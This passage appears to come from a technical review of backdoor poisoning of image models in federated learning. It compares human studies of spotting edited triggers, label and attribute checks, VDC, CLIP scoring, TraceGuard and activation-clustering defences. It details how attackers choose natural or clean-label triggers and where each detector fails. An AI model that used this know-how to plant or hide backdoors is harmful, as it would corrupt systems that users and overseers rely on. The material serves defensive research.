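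If $\rho_p$ is the correlation between two answers from the same person and $\rho_i$ the correlation between two answers about the same image, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (20-1)\,\rho_p + (40-1)\,\rho_i$$

If both correlations are 0.1, which is a guess but not an extreme one, the factor is 6.8. The 800 answers then carry about as much information as 118 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 42% to 60%. This range is compatible with both pure guessing and a modest ability to spot the edits, but it excludes an error rate as low as the 28% for warped signs.

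The images were also selected in a way that favoured the attacker. The team used a language model to suggest objects that look natural with dogs, and a vision-language model to remove edits in which the object was missing or clashed with the background. A real attacker could filter images in the same way, so this doesn't invalidate the result, but it does limit it to well-chosen, well-executed edits. The study covered only the harness. It didn't test the team's other trigger, red flowers, which the team says could look unrealistic on vehicles.

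### Broad smiles, and one image in five

Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, attacked models that separate real faces from computer-generated ones. Their triggers were a broad smile, a broad smile on a younger face, and a rough skin texture found by optimisation. Twenty-two participants marked the images they thought were poisoned. The reported percentages are consistent with 44 answers per type of image, or two images per person. Participants flagged one of the 44 clean images and between four and six of the 44 for each natural trigger. These numbers are too small to show clearly that the rate for any single natural trigger differs from the clean rate. Participants also flagged 27 of 44 images with a white square in the corner and all 44 with a cartoon blended in.

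The fainter smile looked more natural but worked less often as a trigger. With the same share of poisoned images, it worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 97.7% for a broader smile.

Han and colleagues also included WaNet's warping, with its original settings, and participants missed it in 41 of 44 cases (93%). Participants missed 38.6% of warped images in the 2021 study and 42.3% when Wang, Chen and colleagues repeated that test in 2023. The gap between Han's result and the other two probably has more to do with the studies than with the warping. The 2021 participants had the original of every warped sign in the same set. Han's participants saw warped faces among faces with white squares and cartoons, and the slightly warped faces may well have looked clean by comparison.

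A fourth design keeps participants' general suspicion from affecting the result by having them choose one image from each group. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that hides a faint signal in AI-generated training images and leaves the labels correct. Twenty briefed participants saw five images at a time, exactly one of them poisoned, and had to pick it out. Across 200 such groups from each of three datasets, they picked the wrong image 80.2% of the time. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time, so a fooling rate of 80% here is equivalent to 50% in the other designs.

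The share of images that participants flagged makes the four studies easier to compare:

| Study | People | What they had to decide | Altered images flagged | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran | 40 | Is this traffic sign genuine? | 61.4% | 17.4% |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | 40 | Is this a poisoned image, or a photograph with a real harness? | 41.5% | 44.0% |
| Han and colleagues | 22 | Is this face image poisoned? | 9.1–13.6% (natural triggers) | 2.3% |
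| Xiang and colleagues | 20 | Which of these five images is poisoned? | 19.8% | 20.1% |

### Invisible is not the same as plausible

The questions in the table are worded similarly but test different things. In the traffic-sign study, participants look for any alteration. In the harness study, they see the trigger every time and judge whether someone drew it. Asking whether a smiling face is "poisoned" is stranger, because nothing about a smile is wrong. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which covers company logos worked into the training images of image generators, used another wording and counted the images that people flagged as manipulated.

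Xiang and colleagues and Wang, Chen and colleagues both report that people performed at chance level, but for different reasons. In one study people could not see the hidden signal, while in the other they could see the harness but had no reason to object to it. The difference matters if a defender later learns what the trigger is. Someone who knows that sunglasses set off the backdoor can pick out every portrait with sunglasses at a glance, but people who knew all about warping still missed more than a third of the warped signs.

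None of the four studies asked participants whether an image matched its label, and none showed them a client's whole dataset. In the VSSC attack, every dog with an edited-in harness is labeled "Maltese", whatever its breed, so participants asked to check labels might have caught altered images that looked real.

### How well people recognise AI edits

Studies of manipulated photographs in general have more participants than the backdoor studies. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu asked 153 people in ten countries whether photographs were real or AI-edited. The participants correctly identified 71.6% of the real photographs and 63.8% of ordinary edits. Accuracy on edits fell to 56.2% when the areas outside the edit kept their original pixels, as they do with some editing software.

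In that last case, participants flagged 56.2% of the edits but only 28.4% of the real photographs, so they could tell the two apart to a useful degree. With equal numbers of each, they would be right 64% of the time. Nebioglu and colleagues conclude that people are close to guessing, because 56.2% is only 6.2 points above 50%. This is the same mistake as reading a fooling rate on altered images alone, because it ignores how often people flag real photographs.

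A 64% success rate is still of little use for finding rare edits. Suppose an investigator obtains 10,000 photographs, 100 of them edited in the ordinary way. At the rates above, one reviewer would flag 64 of the edited photographs and about 2,800 of the genuine ones. A majority vote among three reviewers who make errors independently would catch 70 and wrongly flag about 1,900. Real reviewers would gain less from voting because they tend to misjudge the same difficult images.

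Whether an edit makes sense in its scene seems to affect detection more than its size does. In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) tracked the gaze of 59 people through their webcams as they judged whether AI had modified each image. The edits were small or large, and either plausible (a cat in place of a dog) or implausible (a toaster in place of the dog). Participants judged 841 of 1,704 edited images correctly, or 49%. They had looked at the edited region in 1,381 cases, so at least 540 of the 863 errors came from people who had looked at the edit. Implausible content roughly doubled the odds of a correct judgment, while size mainly affected whether people looked at the region. The study is small and webcam tracking is imprecise, but if the pattern holds, reviewers would reject the blue cap above a stop sign more readily than the sunglasses.

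Reviewers do much better in some studies. In *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (2026), a majority of reviewers judged between 79% and 84% of AI-edited photographs to be manipulated, depending on the editing model. However, the survey form offered an outline of the edited object beside each photograph, which may have prompted suspicion. Someone checking a client's data would not have one. The editing models, such as GLIDE and early versions of Stable Diffusion, are also several years old.

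For images that AI generated from scratch, the results depend heavily on which images the researchers chose:

- Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, used deliberately difficult cases, and 165 users were right 54% of the time.
- Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 lay people the kind of photographs that appear in consumer disputes, such as damaged goods. They were right 64.8% of the time overall, but did no better than chance on the two strongest of six generators.
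- People were right about 85% of the time on portraits in the data behind *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026).

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a review of nine studies of generated faces, reports that untrained people often perform near chance on high-quality fakes. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026) reports that training improved the judgment of 32 intelligence analysts in a randomised experiment with 2,544 answers. The briefings in the backdoor studies were a lighter form of training, and people who received them did no better than chance on the harnesses.

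### Whether forensic tools do better

Software is much better than people at detecting ordinary AI edits. Nebioglu and colleagues tested two commercial detectors, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, and both were right more than 90% of the time. Hive caught 83% of the edits and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of real photographs. In the example with 10,000 photographs, it would find 83 of the 100 edited ones and raise about 60 false alarms, compared with 2,800 for people.

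Many AI editors compress and rebuild the entire photograph, even to change one small region, which removes some of the fine noise that a camera leaves behind. The detectors are weak because they react to that loss across the whole image. One flagged 91% of real photographs that had gone through the compression step without being edited, compared with 1% of untouched ones. When the areas outside the edit kept their original pixels, the accuracy of both commercial tools dropped to about 55%, and Hive detected only 10% of the edits. B-Free, a research detector designed to avoid such shortcuts, was still 81% accurate overall, but only 56% accurate when the edit covered a fifth of the image or less, as a pair of sunglasses usually would.

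In the study by Nebioglu and colleagues, the share of edits that Hive caught fell by 73 points, while the share that people caught fell by fewer than eight. This is evidence against their argument that people and machines fail together, so human review is not an independent safeguard. People evidently notice something in the edited region itself, although they also raise many false alarms.

Tan and colleagues also gave their dispute photographs to four general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. The models never flagged a real photograph, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images from the hardest generator. Their errors had little in common with people's, so using models and people together would catch more than using either alone. Frontier models are now better than young adults at detecting wholly generated portraits,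 as the title of *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* indicates.

Herath and colleagues did not run a forensic tool on the sunglasses portraits. If their editing tool rebuilt each whole image, a detector might find most of the poisoned ones. However, they also resized the edited images, which could weaken the traces left by editing.

### What a plausible image establishes

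The harness study supports only the claim that briefed people who looked at single photographs, without labels, could not reliably tell a well-drawn object from a real one. The result may not extend to sunglasses, because faces may be harder to edit convincingly. In the study by Nebioglu and colleagues, restoring the original pixels around the edit made people 15.5 points worse at spotting edited faces but barely changed their performance on indoor scenes. They had apparently been noticing small distortions elsewhere in the face. A direct test for sunglasses would mix SABLE's portraits with photographs of people in real sunglasses, and it would need many more than 20 images.

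Even a reviewer who spotted every edit could not reliably detect poisoning. People retouch photographs with AI for innocent reasons, so an honest client's collection may contain many edited images. A poisoned image may also be unedited. The green-car photographs from the 2018 attack were genuine, and both a forensic tool and a careful person would correctly classify them that way.

The same problem arises once a model is in use, because an attacker can train with edited images and then wear the real object. Outside federated learning, Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a face-verification model on faces with green glasses edited in. The backdoor worked 91% of the time on edited test images and 81% of the time on photographs of people wearing real green glasses.

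## Checking labels and whole collections of images

An inspector can spot a wrong label even when the photograph is convincing. In SABLE's dirty-label poisoning, for example, a portrait of a grey-haired person in sunglasses is labelled "black hair". Anyone who reads the label beside the picture can see the error without knowing the trigger or whether someone edited the image. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* that this mismatch makes such images easy for inspectors to remove, although they did not test that on people.

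A reviewer would not need to look at many images. If a share $p$ of a client's images are poisoned and the reviewer draws $m$ at random, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned image is about

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If 300 of 1,000 images are poisoned, as in the face experiment, a random sample of ten includes at least one poisoned image with probability $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. If 100 of 500 are poisoned, as in the stop-sign experiment, the figure is about 89%. The reviewer also has to recognise that the label is wrong. A reviewer who recognises only half of the wrong labels would catch the face attack 80% of the time with ten images and 96% with twenty.

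Small samples often miss the attack when the attacker poisons fewer images. The green-car attack of 2018 used 27 photographs. If these were hidden among 1,000 images, a sample of ten would include at least one of them only 24% of the time.

These figures also apply only if the reviewer sees the images the client trained on. In the standard protocol, clients don't share those images, and a client required to submit samples could send the unedited portraits with their correct labels instead.

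### Wrong labels without an attacker

Honest collections also contain wrong labels, and hair colour is hard to label because dark brown shades into black and light brown into grey. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports what happened when annotators rechecked labels in CelebA, the source of the SABLE portraits. They judged 17% of 500 "gray hair" labels and 3.8% of 953 labels for the absence of grey hair to be wrong. The researchers suspect that ambiguous definitions explain some of the disagreement.

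A single wrong label is therefore weak evidence. If 5% of an honest client's labels are wrong, a sample of ten images contains at least one error 40% of the time. A reviewer could instead check 50 images and reject any client with eight or more errors. That rule would reject the honest client 0.3% of the time and a client with 30% poisoned images 99% of the time. But an honest client could conceivably have a 17% error rate if most of its portraits are labeled "gray hair", and the rule would reject that client 63% of the time. Clients in a federation differ in this way, so one cutoff would not suit all of them.

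### Patterns across a collection

Honest mistakes tend to be scattered, whereas the attacker's wrong labels all pair the same object with the same class. A defender can look for this by counting how often each attribute occurs with each label. Suppose a malicious client has 300 poisoned portraits and 700 ordinary ones. Among the ordinary ones, 30% have black hair and 40 people wear sunglasses, 12 of them black-haired. The client's table is then:

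| | Labelled "black hair" | Other labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 312 | 28 | 340 |
| No sunglasses | 198 | 462 | 660 |
| Total | 510 | 490 | 1,000 |

The first cell holds 312 images, but it would hold only about 340 × 510 / 1,000 = 173 if sunglasses and hair colour were unrelated. Among people in sunglasses, 92% have the label "black hair", compared with 30% of everyone else.

An honest client could produce the same table. Someone with black hair might keep 300 holiday photographs of themselves in sunglasses, while the rest of the collection shows friends and relatives indoors. The table can't distinguish this person from the attacker, but a reviewer can use it to choose which images to check. A handful from the suspicious cell would be enough to tell the two apart, because about 96% of the attacker's images in that cell have a label that the attacker assigned, while the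 holiday photographs are labelled correctly.

The defender also has to know which attributes to count. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022), a study of bias in image models, uses 23 CelebA attributes, including eyeglasses, that each occur more than 500 times with black, blond and brown hair. Testing 23 attributes against four hair colours means 92 comparisons. At a 1% significance level, each honest client would trigger about one false alarm even if no attribute were related to hair colour, and some, such as age, clearly are. The attribute tags are also unreliable. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) documents many inconsistent CelebA tags for eyeglasses, hats and beards. An attacker's edited portraits might also keep the tags of the originals, so the defender would need software that detects sunglasses in the images.

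SABLE also leaves a second pattern, pairs of near-identical images with conflicting labels, which is harder to explain innocently. In the colour study by Herath and colleagues, each malicious client kept the unedited originals of its 300 edited portraits, so the same person appears twice in the same pose, once labelled with the true hair colour and once with the false one. A random sample of ten images would contain both halves of a pair less than 3% of the time, but a program that searches the whole collection for such pairs should find most of the 300. The attacker could avoid this by training without the originals, but part of SABLE's training requires them.

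### Software that compares an image with its label

People cannot check every label in a federation, but multimodal language models, which take both images and text, can answer questions about a picture. The Versatile Data Cleanser, or VDC, from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, uses such a model in three steps:

1. A language model writes questions that follow from the label. For "airplane", one question is whether the object is designed to fly. VDC adds two general questions, such as a request for a short description.
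2. A multimodal model answers the questions from the image alone, without seeing the label.
3. VDC compares the answers with those the label implies and flags the image if fewer than half of them match.

In the 2023 tests, VDC found nearly all poisoned images and wrongly flagged few clean ones. Training on the remaining CIFAR-10 images cut the average attack success rate from 98.0% to 1.6%. All six attacks used artificial triggers, such as patches and warping, but VDC examines the label rather than the trigger, so it should work about as well on semantic triggers such as sunglasses. It also flags accidental labelling mistakes by design, so a flagged image may not come from an attacker. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that VDC cannot detect poisoned images with correct labels.

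VDC did much worse in a retest three years later. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested VDC and their own method against 19 attacks on models that learn from images paired with text.

| Method and test | Poisoned images found | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VDC, CIFAR-10 (2023) | 99.9% | 2.8% |
| VDC, 100 ImageNet classes (2023) | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| VDC, ten dog breeds (2023) | 98.7% | 4.1% |
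| VDC, mean of 19 attacks (2026) | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| VDC, BadSem only (2026) | 32.4% | 10.7% |
| TraceGuard, mean of 19 attacks (2026) | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| TraceGuard, BadSem only (2026) | 99.2% | 5.3% |

Many of the 19 attacks use matching image–text pairs, which VDC was never meant to catch. BadSem, from *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025), is closer to a wrong hair colour label because its text gives the wrong colour or object for an image. VDC found only a third of these images, possibly because one wrong word leaves most of a longer text true, so most of VDC's questions still get the expected answer. With a bare label such as "black hair", every specific question would concern the hair, and VDC might do better. The published tests do not include hair colour, however. VDC originally relied on GPT-3.5 and InstructBLIP, which are far weaker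 than current models.

Even at the poor BadSem rates, VDC could expose a client that poisons heavily. In a collection with 300 poisoned and 700 clean images, it would flag about 97 of the poisoned images and 75 of the clean ones, 172 in all, compared with about 107 in an honest collection of 1,000. At the dog-breed rates, it would flag about 325 images in the poisoned collection and 41 in the honest one. The smaller difference at the BadSem rates is useful only if honest clients have similar false alarm rates, which is doubtful when some have more images of ambiguous hair than others.

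#### Successors to VDC

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, replace the questions with a single score. CLIP is a public model that rates how well a text fits an image. If it gives the label $y$ a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for the image $x$, the mismatch score is

$$S = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

A portrait scores 0.1 if CLIP gives its label a probability of 90%, and 3.9 if the probability is 2%. The method also scores each image with the suspect model, because a backdoored model is unusually confident about images with a trigger. It treats the 10% of images with the highest CLIP scores and the 10% with the lowest scores from the suspect model as poisoned, then retrains the model to forget them.

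Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the average success rate from 97.2% to 0.2%. Two of the attacks change only labels, as the green-car attack did, and their success rates fell from 99% or more to 0.5% or less. The defence can work even when CLIP is inaccurate, as it did on GTSRB, where CLIP recognised only 32.6% of the traffic signs. It failed against one attack on a set of house-number photographs, where CLIP was right 13.4% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

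Flagging a fixed share of images is a problem when checking a single client. It produces suspects even in a clean collection, and only about 5% of the data in the tests was poisoned, far less than in the sunglasses clients. If 30% of a client's images are poisoned, the 10% with the highest CLIP scores can include at most a third of the poisoned images. A fixed cutoff on the score would avoid this, but it would need calibrating for each task.

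TraceGuard, the method of Li and colleagues, compares each example with others in the collection. One of its six measures finds the ten most similar images and asks how similar their texts are:

$$A_i = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(t_i, t_{j_1}) + \mathrm{sim}(t_i, t_{j_2}) + \dots + \mathrm{sim}(t_i, t_{j_{10}})}{10}$$

Here $t_i$ is the text that belongs to image $i$, $j_1$ to $j_{10}$ are the image's ten nearest neighbours, and "sim" is the similarity between two texts as encoded by a fixed public model. When the texts are class labels, the result mostly reflects how many of the ten neighbours share the image's label. A poisoned portrait labelled "black hair" stands out if its neighbours are other grey-haired people, but not if they are the client's other 299 people in sunglasses, because then all ten labels match its own. Another measure is based on phrases that recur in suspicious texts but are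 rare elsewhere, which is little use when the whole text is one of four hair colours.

TraceGuard also has weaknesses in the setting it was designed for. In one attack that used two alternative phrasings of the text, the share of poisoned examples TraceGuard found fell to 12.7%. In another, it missed the poison at every tested poisoning rate below 5%. It also removed 5–10% of the examples from clean single-source collections and 20% from a clean mixed-source collection.

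A backdoor can still work after a defense removes most of the poisoned examples. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned examples in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate stayed at about 94%. In a separate check by Li and colleagues, removing only the detected poison left a success rate of 79%, while removing all of it reduced the rate to 1.6%. In a federation, a defender would therefore do better to exclude a client with many flagged images than to delete only the flagged images.

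Other recent work follows the same approach. Li and colleagues cite MFBD, a 2026 method that uses pretrained models to find images that contradict their text. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) proposes CASCADE, which first separates clearly matching pairs from clearly mismatched ones, then tests each ambiguous pair statistically against the mismatched group.

### Poisoning with correct labels

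An attacker who expects label checks can try to keep the labels correct, most simply by adding photographs of people who belong to the target class and are wearing the trigger. Dao and colleagues tested this outside federated learning, on a model that recognises ten volunteers' faces. The attacker wanted one volunteer in sunglasses to pass for another, so the added photographs showed the second volunteer in sunglasses under the correct name. For four of the five pairs, the attack never worked, even when these photographs made up 10% of the target's images. This agrees with Feng and Stiller's rerun of SABLE, in which correct labels almost eliminated the backdoor.

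For the fifth pair, the attack worked 81.5% of the time with 10% poisoned images, and the model made the mistake the attacker wanted 26.2% of the time even with no poisoned images. The target's own eyeglasses probably resembled the sunglasses. Removing the training photographs with the strongest resemblance sharply reduced the success rate, so an attribute-by-label table could have helped here even though every label was correct.

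A more elaborate attack leaves the sunglasses out of the training data. The attacker slightly changes the pixels in ordinary photographs of the target person and labels them with the correct name. The changes are chosen so that training on these photographs moves the model's parameters in the same direction as training on mislabeled photographs of the first person in sunglasses. Because the labels are correct and no image contains the trigger, neither a label check nor a table of attributes would find anything.

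The best version succeeded 85–99% of the time, depending on the pair, when 5% of the target's images were altered and each pixel value changed by at most 16 out of 255. At a limit of 8, the range was 0–97%. Stronger changes also leave visible noise, but a smoother version at the limit of 8 raised success for one pair from 51.9% to 97.8%. Success also depended on the trigger object. For two pairs at the limit of 8, earrings worked at most 11% of the time, while a fake beard worked at least 71% of the time. On animal photographs, where the trigger was a tennis ball beside a cat, no version succeeded more than 37% of the time.

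People can also trigger these backdoors by accident. When volunteers other than the intended one wore the sunglasses, the model mistook them for the target 13.9% of the time. With the fake beard, the figure was 12.5%. When the intended volunteer wore something that resembled the beard, the model made the mistake 50.8% of the time. Extra training against such errors reduced the first two figures to 2.5% and 3.9%, but the third only to 49.7%. Ordinary users would encounter such mistakes and might report them.

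Dao and colleagues did not test the attack in a federation, where averaging with honest clients could weaken it. The attack also requires photographs of the right person wearing the trigger, as well as knowledge of the model's architecture, which a federated client already has. A client that nobody inspects has no reason to go to this trouble. Credible label checks would therefore make semantic backdoors harder to plant, but would not rule them out.

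### Photographs that already contain the object

Attackers can also use unedited photographs in which the trigger happens to appear, so a forensic tool has no traces of editing to find. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large public collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for suitable objects. They drew a network of objects in which each link records how many images show both objects. Objects with many strong links, such as jeans, chairs and wheels, are candidate triggers. They then chose classes that often appear with the trigger but rarely with one another, so that the model would not confuse them.

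Relabelling the photographs that contain the trigger planted the backdoor. With 20% of the training images poisoned, models trained on sets from Open Images assigned 68% of triggered test images to the target class. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79% to 72%. Four existing defences failed to stop such backdoors. The best of them identified 65% of the poisoned images, but retraining without those images lowered the attack's success rate by only four percentage points on average.

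None of this hides the label, so a genuine photograph of a guitarist in jeans labelled "horse" is an obvious error to a person, and VDC would probably detect it too. Using existing photographs also limits the number and variety of poisoned images, and some datasets contain no suitable object, as Wang, Chen and colleagues point out. That was part of their reason for generating harnesses with an image editor.

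A defender could use the same counting to decide what to look for. Counting objects in public images of the same kind as the clients' data would show which ones occur often enough to serve as ready-made triggers, and the defender could include those in the attribute-by-label tables. This would miss triggers that don't appear in the public images, such as a hat that only the attacker owns.

### Checking data without collecting them

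All of these checks need the client's images, which federated learning is supposed to keep private. A client could run the checks itself and report the result. That would help an honest client whose photographs came from a contaminated source, but a dishonest client could report a false result.

A cryptographic commitment stops a client from swapping in clean images when the server requests some for inspection. The client sends a short digital fingerprint of its whole collection before it learns which images will be requested, and any later swap would change the fingerprint. The client can still commit to a clean collection and train on a different one, and the server still has to inspect some private photographs.

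Attested hardware could close both gaps. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter, and sign a statement identifying the program. The server could require every client to use a program that loads the images, checks the labels, trains on those same images and releases only the update and whether the check passed. The client then couldn't submit a clean copy for checking and train on different images. It also couldn't multiply its update or add SABLE's extra training aims, since the program would do only standard training.

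The attacker would still choose which photographs to load, and correctly labelled images with altered pixels would pass the check. VDC and its successors ran on datasets that one party held in full, so their performance inside such hardware is unknown, and a multimodal model may be too large for a phone's protected area. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas by observing side effects such as memory timing, which is easier for an attacker who owns the machine. A consortium of hospitals could buy suitable servers and agree on one program, but a network of millions of assorted phones would have to exclude many honest users or accept updates without attestation.

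## Clustering the activations of training examples

A program with access to a client's images can run them through the trained network and compare the features of all the examples that share a label. The best-known detectors of this kind depend on latent separability, which means that poisoned examples form a separate cluster. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that such clusters appear under many different attacks, and then designed attacks that suppress them.

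### Activation Clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) start from the idea that a backdoored network can give two images the same label for different reasons. It recognises a real speed limit sign by its own features. It recognises a poisoned example, such as a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit", by the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. Their method, Activation Clustering, looks for this difference in five steps:

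1. Train the network on the suspect data, run every training example through it and record the features from the last hidden layer.
2. Sort the features by label.
3. Reduce each example's features to ten numbers, because distances between points become less informative when there are hundreds of dimensions.
4. Split each label's examples into two groups with k-means, which places two centres and repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer one.
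5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two groups even when no examples are poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to decide whether a group is poisoned, the quickest of which is to compare the groups' sizes. In their tests, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poisoned examples usually split 85 to 15.

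A second test measures how cohesive the groups are. If $a$ is an example's average distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the other group, its silhouette score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An average silhouette score near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and one near 0 means the split is arbitrary. Clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11 and poisoned classes 0.09 to 0.33. Because these ranges overlap, no cutoff separates them perfectly.

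The third test, which Chen and colleagues recommend, is slower. The defender trains a new network without the suspect group, then uses it to classify that group. The network mostly assigns genuine examples the label they already have and poisoned examples the class they came from.

In the 2018 experiments, the method separated genuine handwritten digits from poisoned ones, which had a small pattern in the corner, with nearly 100% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels achieved 58.6%. The method also found every stop sign with a sticker, and it still worked when three digits were combined into one varied class.

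Chen and colleagues also suggest showing a person a mosaic of each group's images. A reviewer can easily spot the problem when every image in a mosaic is labelled "speed limit" but shows a stop sign with a sticker. For hair colour, the equivalent would be a mosaic of grey-haired people in sunglasses, all labelled "black hair". The software would only have to choose which images to show, and the reviewer would check the labels.

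### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of splitting the class in two. For each label, the defender subtracts the average features $\bar{R}$ from the features $R(x_i)$ of every example $x_i$. The next step is to find the direction $v$ along which these centred features vary most, which mathematicians call the top singular vector. The score is the squared distance from the average along that direction:

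$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network. If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of a class could be poisoned, the method removes $1.5\,\varepsilon$ of every class, to allow for imperfect ranking.

A toy example with a single feature, height, shows when this works. Suppose a class has eight clean points at height 0 and two poisoned points at height 3. The average is 0.6, so each clean point scores $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and each poisoned point scores $2.4^2 = 5.76$. Removing the two highest-scoring points removes exactly the poisoned points. Activation Clustering would also succeed, because k-means would put the two poisoned points in a small group of their own.

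Now suppose that the clean points vary naturally, with four at height 1 and four at −1, and that the poisoned points lie at 0.5. The average is 0.1. The clean points score 0.81 or 1.21, and the poisoned points score the lowest, at 0.16. K-means also fails, because it groups the poisoned points with the four clean ones at height 1, so the smaller group contains only clean points.

Both methods can also fail when the groups are far apart, if there is too much poison. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the class is poisoned and lies at distance $d$ from the clean points. The average then lies at $\pi d$, and the scores are

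$$\text{clean: } (\pi d)^2 \qquad \text{poisoned: } \big((1-\pi)\,d\big)^2$$

Poisoned points score higher than clean points only if $\pi$ is below one half. At one half, all scores are equal. With two clean points at 0 and eight poisoned points at 3, the scores from the first example are reversed, so the defender deletes the clean points.

The proof by Tran and colleagues requires the poisoned fraction $\varepsilon$ to be less than $1/2$. It guarantees that clean and poisoned examples can be separated if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds each group's variance in any direction. With 10% poison, the averages must be about 7.7$\sigma$ apart, and with 30% about 4.5$\sigma$. A smaller poisoned fraction therefore requires a larger distance, although the method may still work when this condition fails.

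Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with triggers of one or a few coloured pixels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In nine of the 16 main runs the method removed all of them, and in the worst run it left 57 of 250. Retraining lowered the attack success rate, which had been between 74% and 99.9%, to within about one percentage point of a clean model's error rate.

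### Allowing for ordinary variation

Clustering fails in the toy example with clean points at ±1 because ordinary variation among the clean points hides the poisoned ones. Two later detectors estimate that variation and correct for it.

**SCAn**, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer of Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, estimates the variation from other classes. It treats an example's features as the sum of two parts,

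$$r = \mu_c + e$$

where $\mu_c$ is the same for every example of class $c$, and $e$ covers things like pose and lighting. SCAn assumes that $e$ follows the same distribution in every class, and estimates that distribution from a small set of clean images. For each class, it then compares how well one group and two groups explain the features:

$$J_c = 2\log\frac{P(\text{features}\mid \text{two groups})}{P(\text{features}\mid \text{one group})}$$

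Two groups always fit somewhat better, so SCAn flags a class only if its $J_c$ is far above the median for all classes.

Tang and colleagues developed SCAn to catch an attack that defeats simple clustering. The attacker adds "cover" images, which contain the trigger but have correct labels, and mislabels triggered images from only one class. The network has to classify images by the trigger together with the rest of the image, so the poisoned features move closer to the ordinary ones. On traffic signs, with the cutoff set to catch 95% of poisoned classes, Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes and SCAn 0.15%. Without cover images, neither method flagged any clean classes. Qi and colleagues later found that the same attack still leaves a visible gap if the network trains with ordinary data augmentation, such as flipped and shifted copies of images, so clustering may work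 better than the 77.5% figure suggests.

SCAn needs few clean images; in one test, 0.3% of the dataset was enough. Its assumptions suit faces and traffic signs, where each class is one person or one kind of sign, better than they suit hair colour. Grey-haired people are older on average, so the variation within "grey hair" probably differs from that within "black hair". A median over four hair colours is also a weak standard for judging which class is abnormal. And if the clean images include people in sunglasses, SCAn would treat sunglasses as ordinary variation and give them less weight, so it would have to detect the poison mainly from the hair.

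**SPECTRE** uses the suspect class itself to estimate the average and spread of the clean examples. It does this with robust statistics, which limit the influence of outliers. It then rescales the features so that ordinary variation is equal in every direction, a step called whitening, and looks for outliers. According to the 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, SPECTRE improves detection when the spectral signal is weak.

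Adding a second feature, width, shows why whitening helps. The clean points stay at height ±1 and the poisoned points at 0.5, but the clean points now also have a width of ±0.1, in every combination with height, and the poisoned points have a width of 0.6. Height still varies far more than width, so Spectral Signatures scores points almost entirely by height and again ranks the poisoned points lowest. Whitening divides each feature by its spread among the clean points, which is 1 for height and 0.1 for width, so the poisoned points now have a width of 6 and the clean points ±1. Width becomes the main direction of variation, and the poisoned points score about 23, while no clean point scores much above 5.

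SPECTRE works only if it estimates the spread of the clean examples well, which requires most of the class to be clean. Like the older methods, it is therefore weak when more than half of a class is poisoned.

### Photographs of people wearing real objects

Most tests of these detectors used artificial triggers. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested them on physical objects. They photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, taking 535 photographs without a trigger and 2,670 with one of seven objects: sunglasses, a bandana, earrings, coloured dot stickers, white tape and two temporary face tattoos. The models' task was to identify the volunteer in each photograph. The attacker chose one object and relabelled photographs of people wearing it as a single target person.

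With 25% of the training images poisoned, the sunglasses backdoor worked 94% to 100% of the time on three kinds of network. The earrings backdoor worked only 69% of the time on VGG-16, because face-recognition networks make little use of the edge of the face. The researchers therefore left earrings out of the defence tests.

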